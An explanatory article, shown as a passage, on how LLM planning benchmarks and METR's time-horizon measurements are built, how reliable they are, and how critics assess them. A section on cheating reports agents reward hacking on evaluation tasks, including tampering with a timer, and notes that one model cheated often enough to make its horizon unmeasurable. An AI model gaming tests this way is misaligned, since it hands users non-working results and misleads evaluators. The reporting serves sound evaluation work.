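That conclusion is too broad for the models they ran. None of the 15 is newer than 2025, and they include GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models. They also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for GPT OSS, which is very little for a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek R1 listed the legal actions correctly 5% of the time, compared with 21% for DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model. A reasoning model that hit the token limit before reaching its answer would score poorly like this. But raising the limit for GPT OSS brought no clear improvement, so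 the limit may not explain every low score.

The scoring was also strict, since a list of legal actions earned nothing if it missed one action or included an extra one. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would have risen from 44% to 57%. A classical planner needs the complete list to search properly, but someone writing a plan only needs one suitable legal action at a time. GPT-5's valid plans on the competition problems show that it can often find suitable actions, even if it might still do badly at listing all the legal ones.

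One of the eight tasks is close to optimal planning, because the model must name an action that shortens the shortest remaining plan by one step. Choosing such an action every time would produce an optimal plan. o1-preview answered 80% of these questions correctly. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would choose ten correct actions in a row only about 11% of the time.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) uses the same benchmark to test whether planning is a single ability. It applies item response theory, a method for analysing exam results. In the simplest version, each model has one ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. If a single ability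 determined the results, a model that was better at one planning job would be better at all of them.

The study instead argues for two distinct planning abilities. The earlier scores also don't fit neatly with a single ability. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini scored 78% to o1-preview's 26% at finding the first illegal step in a plan, but did worse on the other seven tasks. Some of the gap on that one task may be trivial, though, because 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by exactly one step.

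### SokoBench

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep walking in one direction. The paper tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT OSS 120B on corridors between 5 and 100 squares long, and counted an answer as correct only if it had exactly the right number of moves. Accuracy fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The paper takes this to suggest a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

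They suggest a simpler explanation for the errors, which is that the model miscounts squares. There is nothing to choose in a corridor, so the model mainly has to count. If it miscounts with probability *p* at each square, they estimate that its chance of success in a corridor of length ℓ is about (1 − *p*)^ℓ. An error rate of 2% per square would give a 60% chance of success for 25 squares and 13% for 100.

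In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner then found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. The description was usually valid PDDL, but it often gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem. The failure persisted even when the model didn't have to plan, which is strong evidence that planning wasn't the main cause.

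Other models have since done better. On the longest corridors, with 90 to 100 squares, La Malfa and colleagues report 76% for Gemini 3 Flash and 34% for GPT-5, compared with about 13% for GPT-5-mini in the original study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, scored 78%. These scores are doubtful if GPT-5-mini graded these answers too, because it would have had to count the sequences it had trouble counting. Still, they don't support a fixed limit of about 25 moves for all language models.

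### DeepPlanning and other practical tests

The failures on practical tasks are harder to dismiss. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026 by Alibaba's Qwen team, tests agents on 120 trips to plan and 120 shopping lists to fill. The agent can use tools up to 400 times to look up information. For a trip, it must produce a minute-by-minute schedule with costs, allowing for things the traveller didn't mention, such as an attraction being closed that day. For shopping, it must find the one correct set of products, and coupon rules can make a basket with a more expensive item cheaper overall. Software checks the result.

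| Model | Trips fully correct | Shopping fully correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 35.0% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 22.7% | 45.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 5.9% | 51.7% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.4% | 8.6% | 4.5% |

The last row somewhat supports the suspicion about GPT-5.4's PlanBench scores, since switching off reasoning can make a strong model look very weak. The Gemini 3 Flash result matters more, because the model scored about 97% on PlanBench but produced a fully correct trip about one time in 17. A near-perfect score on formal problems is therefore a poor guide to success at this kind of task.

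GPT-5.2's scores suggest that occasional slips account for most of its failures on trips, as they did for GPT-4-Turbo on TravelPlanner, although Zhang and colleagues say the results expose "fundamental limitations" in planning over long tasks. GPT-5.2 averaged an 88.5% pass rate across eight groups of commonsense checks, and met all the traveller's personal requests 83.3% of the time. If these successes were independent, about 31% of its trips would be fully correct, close to the actual 35%. Occasional slips still leave the traveller with a faulty trip, but an agent that checked its schedule before delivering it could catch many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that even the best agents sometimes skipped a necessary search, and did not reliably check the whole plan or go back to revise earlier choices.

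*PlanBench-XL* (June 2026) tests somewhat newer models, but shares little with PlanBench except its name. Agents have to find their way through a very large collection of tools to complete a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, GPT-5.4 51.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2%. These scores suggest that practical planning remained difficult for most of these models in mid-2026, though they can't show how the same models would do on DeepPlanning.

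### Which claims about planning survive

"Language models cannot plan" is now false if it means that no language model can write a valid plan for a small formal problem, solve one whose names are disguised, or write a plan of several hundred steps without a mistake. One reliable counterexample is enough to refute each of these claims, and the competition results provide several, in which a validator checked every step. Claims about ordinary models that answer without reasoning have held up much better. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 20 out of 360.

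A language model still can't guarantee a correct plan. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 competition problems. A model can also present an invalid plan as a solution, whereas a classical planner returns only valid plans. DeepPlanning tests agents on practical tasks with many linked requirements. Its best agent got fewer than half of them completely right, and no result from a newer model on that test has changed that yet.

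Other versions of the claim are untested on current models. The competition study did not require the shortest plan, so it does not show whether models can plan optimally on large problems. None of these studies gives newer models the test of impossible goals that o1-preview mostly failed. They also give no scores for models released since mid-2026, and a failure can go out of date within months. GPT-4.1's developers, for example, replaced it the same year with a model that solved ten times as many problems.

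## How is a time horizon measured, and how fast has it grown?

A planning benchmark reports how many problems a model solved, whereas METR converts an agent's results into a length of time, called a time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the people's times. The time horizon of the best public models rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to about twelve hours in February 2026. METR's November 2026 results reportedly put the best model at about a work week. All these values are rough, and the rate of growth is better established than any one of them.

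### Choosing tasks and timing people

For the original study, Kwa and colleagues combined three collections of tasks. SWAA has 66 tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours. Apart from the shortest, nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result.

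One of the short tasks, which takes a person about three seconds, is to say which of four file names belongs to a shell script. The data-conversion job from the start of this account is a medium task and takes just under an hour. One of the long tasks takes about eight hours and involves a Python program that tests trades against past market data. The agent has to make the program many times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor, without changing what it does.

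A task can't count as long merely because it repeats. In an example from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current results, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR wants tasks that nobody could easily split up among several people, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. (Whether such tasks also test planning is a separate question.)

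METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean limits the effect of one very slow person, and it suits an analysis that treats every doubling of time as an equal step.

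For some tasks, METR has no reliable human completion times, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

Neither the people METR hires nor the agent has seen the project before, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had maintained the same code for years might need much less time.

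### Running the agents

METR first uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold for a new model and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and the amount of text. A program scores each run. Software and human reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task, and correct the scores where they find it. The process takes at least a week or two.

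The scaffold affects the result somewhat. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it reran five models on the original tasks. GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These changes are not trivial, but all lie within the uncertainty METR had already reported.

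### From results to a horizon

The remaining step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. METR's model is:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

The number *a* sets the agent's general level, and each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by *b*. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which b · log₂(human time) equals *a*. At 80% the log-odds are about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

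METR's formula resembles the item response model from the work on ACPBench Hard. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from which models passed and failed the task.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file as of October 2026, gives it a 50% horizon of about 12.0 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, or 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, which makes 3.36 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.39 over those 3.36 doublings, so *b* is about 0.41. With time in minutes, *a* is 0.41 times log₂(720), or about 3.9. Those two numbers fix the whole curve:

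| Human time | Success rate implied for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The curve is quite flat, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by only about a third. The success rate of an agent with a twelve-hour horizon therefore doesn't drop sharply at twelve hours. The agent still fails one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour, and it should finish some tasks that take a person a week.

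The figure of 5 minutes at 95% is an extrapolation. METR publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons, and explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. For example, if a scoring mistake made 2% of tasks impossible, those tasks would account for almost half of the failures that a 95% success rate allows.

A 95% horizon calculated this way is unstable, as two measurements of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, show. On METR's original tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With the larger set of tasks and a corrected fit, the 50% horizon is almost the same, at 4.9 hours, but the 80% horizon is 49 minutes. The calculation used for Opus 4.6 gives a 95% horizon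 of about 2 minutes from the older values and about 6.5 minutes from the newer ones.

METR's formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at a fairly steady rate elsewhere. The 95% figure for Opus 4.6 falls inside that flat stretch. If the model does about equally well on 3-minute and 25-minute tasks, a tiny error in its success rate could move the 95% figure from one end of the stretch to the other.

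An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the time a task takes people leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular agent.

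### Growth since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the measurement. It added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or openings for reward hacking. In the table below, the values marked "January" come from the January release, and those marked "corrected" are later values from METR's data file, as Metavert gives them. The last row comes from press coverage of the November 2026 update.

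| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 1.1, January |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.1, January |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.1, January |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 1.1, January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 1.1, corrected |
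| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 1.1, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – | November 2026 update |

The table lists only record-holders, and many new models fall short of the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) has a horizon of 6.4 hours, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) has one of 5.7 hours. METR also skips some models. In August 2026, its page still had no values for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

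Models can rank differently by their 80% horizons than by their 50% horizons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80% horizon is about 90 minutes, compared with 70 for Opus 4.6, although its 50% horizon is only about half as long as Opus 4.6's. The intervals overlap so much that neither model clearly leads at 80%, but the 50% figures are still a poor guide for a company choosing an agent for work that nobody will check. Among the recent models that Metavert lists, the 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. METR finds that both have grown at a similar rate, so the ratio between them does not seem to be shrinking.

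A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, and so does the trend across models. When METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it has no rigid rule for choosing them.

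On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Too strong a penalty can make the curve too flat, and for an agent that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0 (17%), so articles from February 2026 often give the higher number. It barely changed the estimate of how fast horizons are growing.

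People quote several doubling times for that trend, and most of them are correct for some stretch of the data:

| Models included | Version | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 1.0 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 1.1, January | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2023 | 1.1, corrected | 129 days (104–158) | 7.1 times |
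| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | 1.1, January | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time is about seven months when measured from 2019 and about three months when measured from 2024. The starting year affects the result more than the version of METR's estimates does. The shorter periods also contain few models, because METR re-estimated only 14 for version 1.1. One unusual model can therefore shift the result.

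In recent years, time horizons have doubled faster than once every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings in a year, or one roughly every 100 days. At seven months per doubling, the record in February 2026 would have been a little over three hours, below the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval. The starting value is uncertain too, but it would have to be near the top of its own interval for the slower rate to fit.

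Fithian's flat stretch may explain some of the earlier growth. If tasks of 3 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for an AI, a modest improvement can carry a model from one to the other. Horizons grew over a similar range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Fithian concludes that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the leading models had passed it by then and horizons kept doubling about as fast as before.

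### How much depends on the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, though it often rests on a few people or a guess. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that these people are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. He thinks it is hard to say what anyone can learn of substance from the measure.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

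Failed attempts also matter because METR averages only the successful human ones. Suppose two people finish a task in three hours and three others give up after six. The recorded time is three hours, although most people would need longer. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points out a bias in the other direction, that people new to a project take longer than experts who know it, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

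The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation because if every human time is too short by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too short by that proportion, and the number of doublings between any two models stays the same. Even if failed attempts raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, they would add only a fifth of a doubling to the roughly eight between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

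Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a statement like "this model can do twelve-hour tasks", but a weaker reason to distrust the measured growth in time horizons. The growth could still be biased if METR's strongest people took on the hardest tasks, because the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. In that case, recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and progress would have been faster. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

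### Too few long tasks

METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

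This makes it hard to measure a strong agent. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. In April 2026, when he wrote, the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. David Rein of METR had already warned readers that METR really means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

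The lower ends of the intervals are more informative than the upper ends. Claude Mythos Preview's interval starts at 8.5 hours and GPT-5's ends at 8.0, so Mythos Preview almost certainly has the longer horizon. But it is impossible to say with any confidence that Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus 4.6, because nearly all of its interval lies inside Opus 4.6's. METR now warns on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

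Agents may be able to complete longer tasks than a test contains. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where the agents can easily check their progress. In one example, MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR says current agents can do this for programs that would take people weeks. These projects are unusually easy to check, so they don't give a horizon for software work in general, but they do show that 16 hours is a limit of the test.

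### When agents cheat

Cheating by agents became a serious problem for measuring time horizons in 2026. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. According to Metavert's account of METR's Frontier Risk Report from May, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Metavert infers that cheating inflates the longest time horizons. Only cheating that reviewers miss should have this effect, because METR corrects the scores of the runs they catch.

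In June 2026 METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated too often. The result depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

A made-up example shows how the gap can get so large. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A flat curve turns these differences into much larger differences in the horizon. With Opus 4.6's slope of 0.41, going from 20% to 50% on the same task corresponds to more than three doublings of the horizon.

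Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for measuring how much work gets done, since the employer of a cheating agent doesn't end up with a working program. It may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the cheating runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is probably too generous, since an agent has more reason to cheat on tasks that it can't otherwise finish. The figure of 270 hours is far longer than almost any task in the set and measures little except how easy the tests were to fool. METR said that it considers none of the three treatments robust.

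The most defensible reading is that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is at least 11.3 hours and that its true value is unknown. A horizon of 11.3 hours would not have been a new record, since it is slightly below Opus 4.6's twelve hours. Anyone who fits a trend to 2026 has to decide how to treat such a model, and that choice alone could make the trend visibly faster or slower.

### The November 2026 update

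METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In their title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. It also added more open-ended tasks, on which models did less well when the work called for judgment.

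*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. This doubling time is around 110 days, which means task length grows tenfold per year. It falls between METR's estimates of 129 days for the period since 2023, from its corrected data, and 89 days for the period since 2024, from its January data.

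The new values roughly agree with the old trend. If the record had doubled every 129 days from Opus 4.6's twelve hours in February, it would have reached 40 hours in late September, the month OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The agreement matters because METR now has tasks long enough to test such an agent, while the old set had almost none. It is not fully independent confirmation, since the January revision had already shown that changing the tasks can change the trend.

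The measured horizon also depends heavily on how METR judged the difficulty of the added tasks, to which Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix. According to Newsroom America, difficulty for most tasks is still the time that human testers needed. Measuring this gets expensive as tasks get longer. Timing five people on one 40-hour task takes up to 200 hours of skilled work, and some may not finish. METR had already relied on estimates for most of its tasks of eight hours or more, and press accounts also describe the longest new tasks by their estimated times. If people would need 80 hours for tasks that METR puts at 40, a horizon of one work week should be two. An error in only the longest tasks would also change the doubling time, whereas an error of the same proportion in every task would not.

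## Do long software tasks actually test planning?

Some long software tasks probably do test planning, but a time horizon can't show which ones. A task can take a person eight hours because each decision limits the later ones, or because there is a lot to read and look up. On METR's tasks, the time a person needs predicts fairly well how often agents succeed, whatever the reason for the length. It is a much weaker predictor in some other kinds of work.

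### Two ways to fill eight hours

Suppose two programming jobs each take a skilled person eight hours. One is to get an old program running on a new operating system. The program stops with an error, the programmer fixes the part that failed, and the program runs a little further before it stops again. The other job is to write software that stores a shop's sales records and answers ten kinds of question about them, using very little memory. The programmer has to decide early how to arrange the records. An arrangement that suits the first nine questions may make the tenth impossible to answer in the memory available, and changing the arrangement at that point means rewriting most of the software.

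Planning helps much more with the sales records than with repairing the old program. Each step of the repair depends on the one before, but nobody could work out the sequence in advance, because each fault stays hidden until the previous one is fixed. The programmer mostly needs knowledge and patience. The repair would still meet METR's preference for tasks that are hard to divide, because several people couldn't easily share it.

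METR's calculation uses only how long each task takes a human and whether the agent passed. An agent that always repairs the old program and always fails with the sales records would pass half of its runs on eight-hour tasks, and so would an agent with the opposite results. The two jobs would therefore affect both agents' time horizons equally, even though only one of the agents has shown that it can think ahead.

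METR's real tasks are harder to classify. Marcus and Davis describe one that took people 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. The program has to match payments that arrive at different times, in different currencies and time zones, without processing any of them twice, and the instructions are 3,000 words long. A poor early choice about how to store times could cause problems throughout, but people probably spend much of the time getting many separate rules right. For the seven machine learning problems from RE-Bench, the eight-hour figure is a time allowance. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so the human time doesn't reflect how many decisions the problem requires.

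A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues suggests that much of a task's length can come from unfamiliarity with the code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, presumably because the contractors first had to learn how the code worked. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project.

Some of that learning may be very easy for a language model. Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. But unfamiliar code seems to make tasks harder for agents too, because their success rate on METR's code was about what the contractors' times would predict and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

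### How well human time predicts difficulty

Length could have many causes and still be a good guide to which tasks agents find hard. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs passed it, and at the same time fitted a curve *f* that converts human time into difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + task effect

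The curve is flexible but never slopes downwards. The family effect covers groups of similar tasks, and the task effect covers whatever else makes one task harder or easier than others of the same length.

By one rough standard, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of its difficulty if it accounts for about as much of the variation in difficulty as everything else combined. It meets that standard over METR's whole range of tasks.

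The exception is the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks vary in difficulty but longer ones are barely harder on average. A tenfold jump in the horizon is therefore much easier there than further up. Nguyen and Fithian compared an AI with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon. At every task length they plotted, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, the gap in success was much smaller than for other jumps in the horizon. Perhaps the extra minutes in this range are mostly spent on reading and typing, which add little difficulty for an AI, but the data don't show that.

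They also extend METR's finding that, among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always passed some and always failed others. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length, an agent's runs on a task would be all passes or all failures about 60% of the time, but the real proportion was 83%. Something about the task other than its length therefore often determines whether a given agent can do it. That could be a need for planning, but it could also be a need for obscure knowledge or a fault in the task.

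Nguyen and Fithian don't claim to settle what the tasks measure. They list five questions about the validity of a time horizon, and simply assume favourable answers to these three:

1. Are the tasks representative of real ones?
2. Are one number for a task's difficulty and one for an AI's ability enough?
3. Does human time mean the same thing across tasks, and has METR measured it well?

These analyses test only whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal gains in the horizon mean the same thing across the scale. They assume that a single score can capture ability and that human time means the same thing on every task. Whether long tasks test planning depends on those assumptions. If planning is a separate ability, a single score will hide it. And if people spend most of their time reading on one task and deciding on another, human time doesn't mean the same thing on both.

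### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same relationship in nine existing benchmarks. In competitive programming, success fell steeply as problems got longer. METR suspects this is because the longer problems are also harder in other ways. That could equally be true of METR's own tasks.

Questions about videos gave a very different result. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of them correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculates that, at that rate of decline, the model's success would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Taken literally, that calculation would give this 2024 model a horizon of over 16 hours for video, longer than Claude Opus 4.6's horizon for software.

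METR concluded that a time horizon may be the wrong measure for questions about videos. It suspects that a question about a long video takes no more basic steps than one about a short video. To check whether irrelevant footage was the problem, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions that came with a record of which segments mattered. Success was at most very weakly related to the length of those segments. However, video length isn't the same as the time a person needs to answer, since a person can skip through a video, and METR found no human times to use instead.

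OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. This result is more surprising because the jobs resemble METR's own tasks. Thomas Kwa wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that he still couldn't explain the result.

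*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test outside software. It collected over 60,000 ratings of answers that 41 models gave to about 12,000 written work tasks. The raters had experience of the relevant job, and an answer counted as a success if they thought a manager would accept it without edits. The average success rate was 60%, and it was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take people ten times as long. On METR's data, the same method gives a drop of about 26 points from a 60% success rate for the same increase in time.

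In its cross-domain study, METR considers a time horizon meaningful only if doubling the time a task takes humans multiplies the odds of failure by at least 1.28 for enough of the models. The slope Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to about 1.08. They report that the length of task models can complete doubles every 2.7 months, but with a curve this flat, a tiny improvement moves the horizon a long way, so they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

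Mertens and colleagues also checked some possible reasons for the difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope, and errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the tasks themselves explain it, because METR's are more deterministic and theirs are more open-ended.

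The format may matter at least as much. In computing and mathematical jobs, their slope was about as flat as the average, so being about software isn't enough to make a task's length matter. Their prompts were about 150 words long and contained all the necessary information, and the model replied with at most 700 words, without opening a file or testing anything. A job that takes a person ten hours usually involves finding things out and trying them, so this format removes much of what made the job long. The raters also judged only the text, so a plan could pass even if it would have failed in practice.

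Mertens and colleagues offer a way of reading the slope that bears directly on planning. Suppose a task requires a chain of steps, and one fatal error anywhere in the chain ruins the result. The number of steps grows with human time *T* as:

number of steps = N₀ · T^γ

If γ is 1, a task that takes twice as long has twice as many dependent steps. If γ is 0.25, a task has to be 16 times as long to have twice as many. A larger γ makes the success curve steeper. On this reading, METR's steep slope is a sign that its longer tasks contain longer chains of dependent steps.

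This is some of the better evidence that METR's tasks test extended autonomous goal pursuit, but it is indirect. The slope also depends on how unpredictably models fail, and Mertens and colleagues stress that their results don't rely on this interpretation. A long chain of steps also doesn't have to involve a plan. Repairing the old program takes many dependent steps, but the error message usually makes the next one clear.

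### The critics and METR's replies

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* describes human time as a common measure for very different kinds of task. Marcus and Davis argue that no such measure exists, because the time people need depends on too many things. They note that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, and say that averaging the two times makes little sense.

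The video results support them, since they show that a task can get longer without getting much harder for a model. Kwa largely agrees that human time isn't a universal scale. He notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that a time horizon doesn't apply to every collection of tasks.

The objection is weaker within METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI a plain ability score, without using their curve to convert it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. Someone who rejects minutes as a unit would therefore still see nearly the same progress in METR's results.

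Whether this was progress in planning depends on what the tasks required. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range that leading agents moved through in 2025. If most of those 14 happened to require knowledge more than foresight, the year's progress would be weak evidence about planning.

Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic, relying mainly on differences from real work that METR itself lists. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit the resources an agent may use. Very few punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. The tolerance for mistakes matters most for planning, because it makes these tasks the forgiving kind that sceptics describe. Resource limits also matter, because keeping to a budget was one of the things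 GPT-4-Turbo did worst when planning trips.

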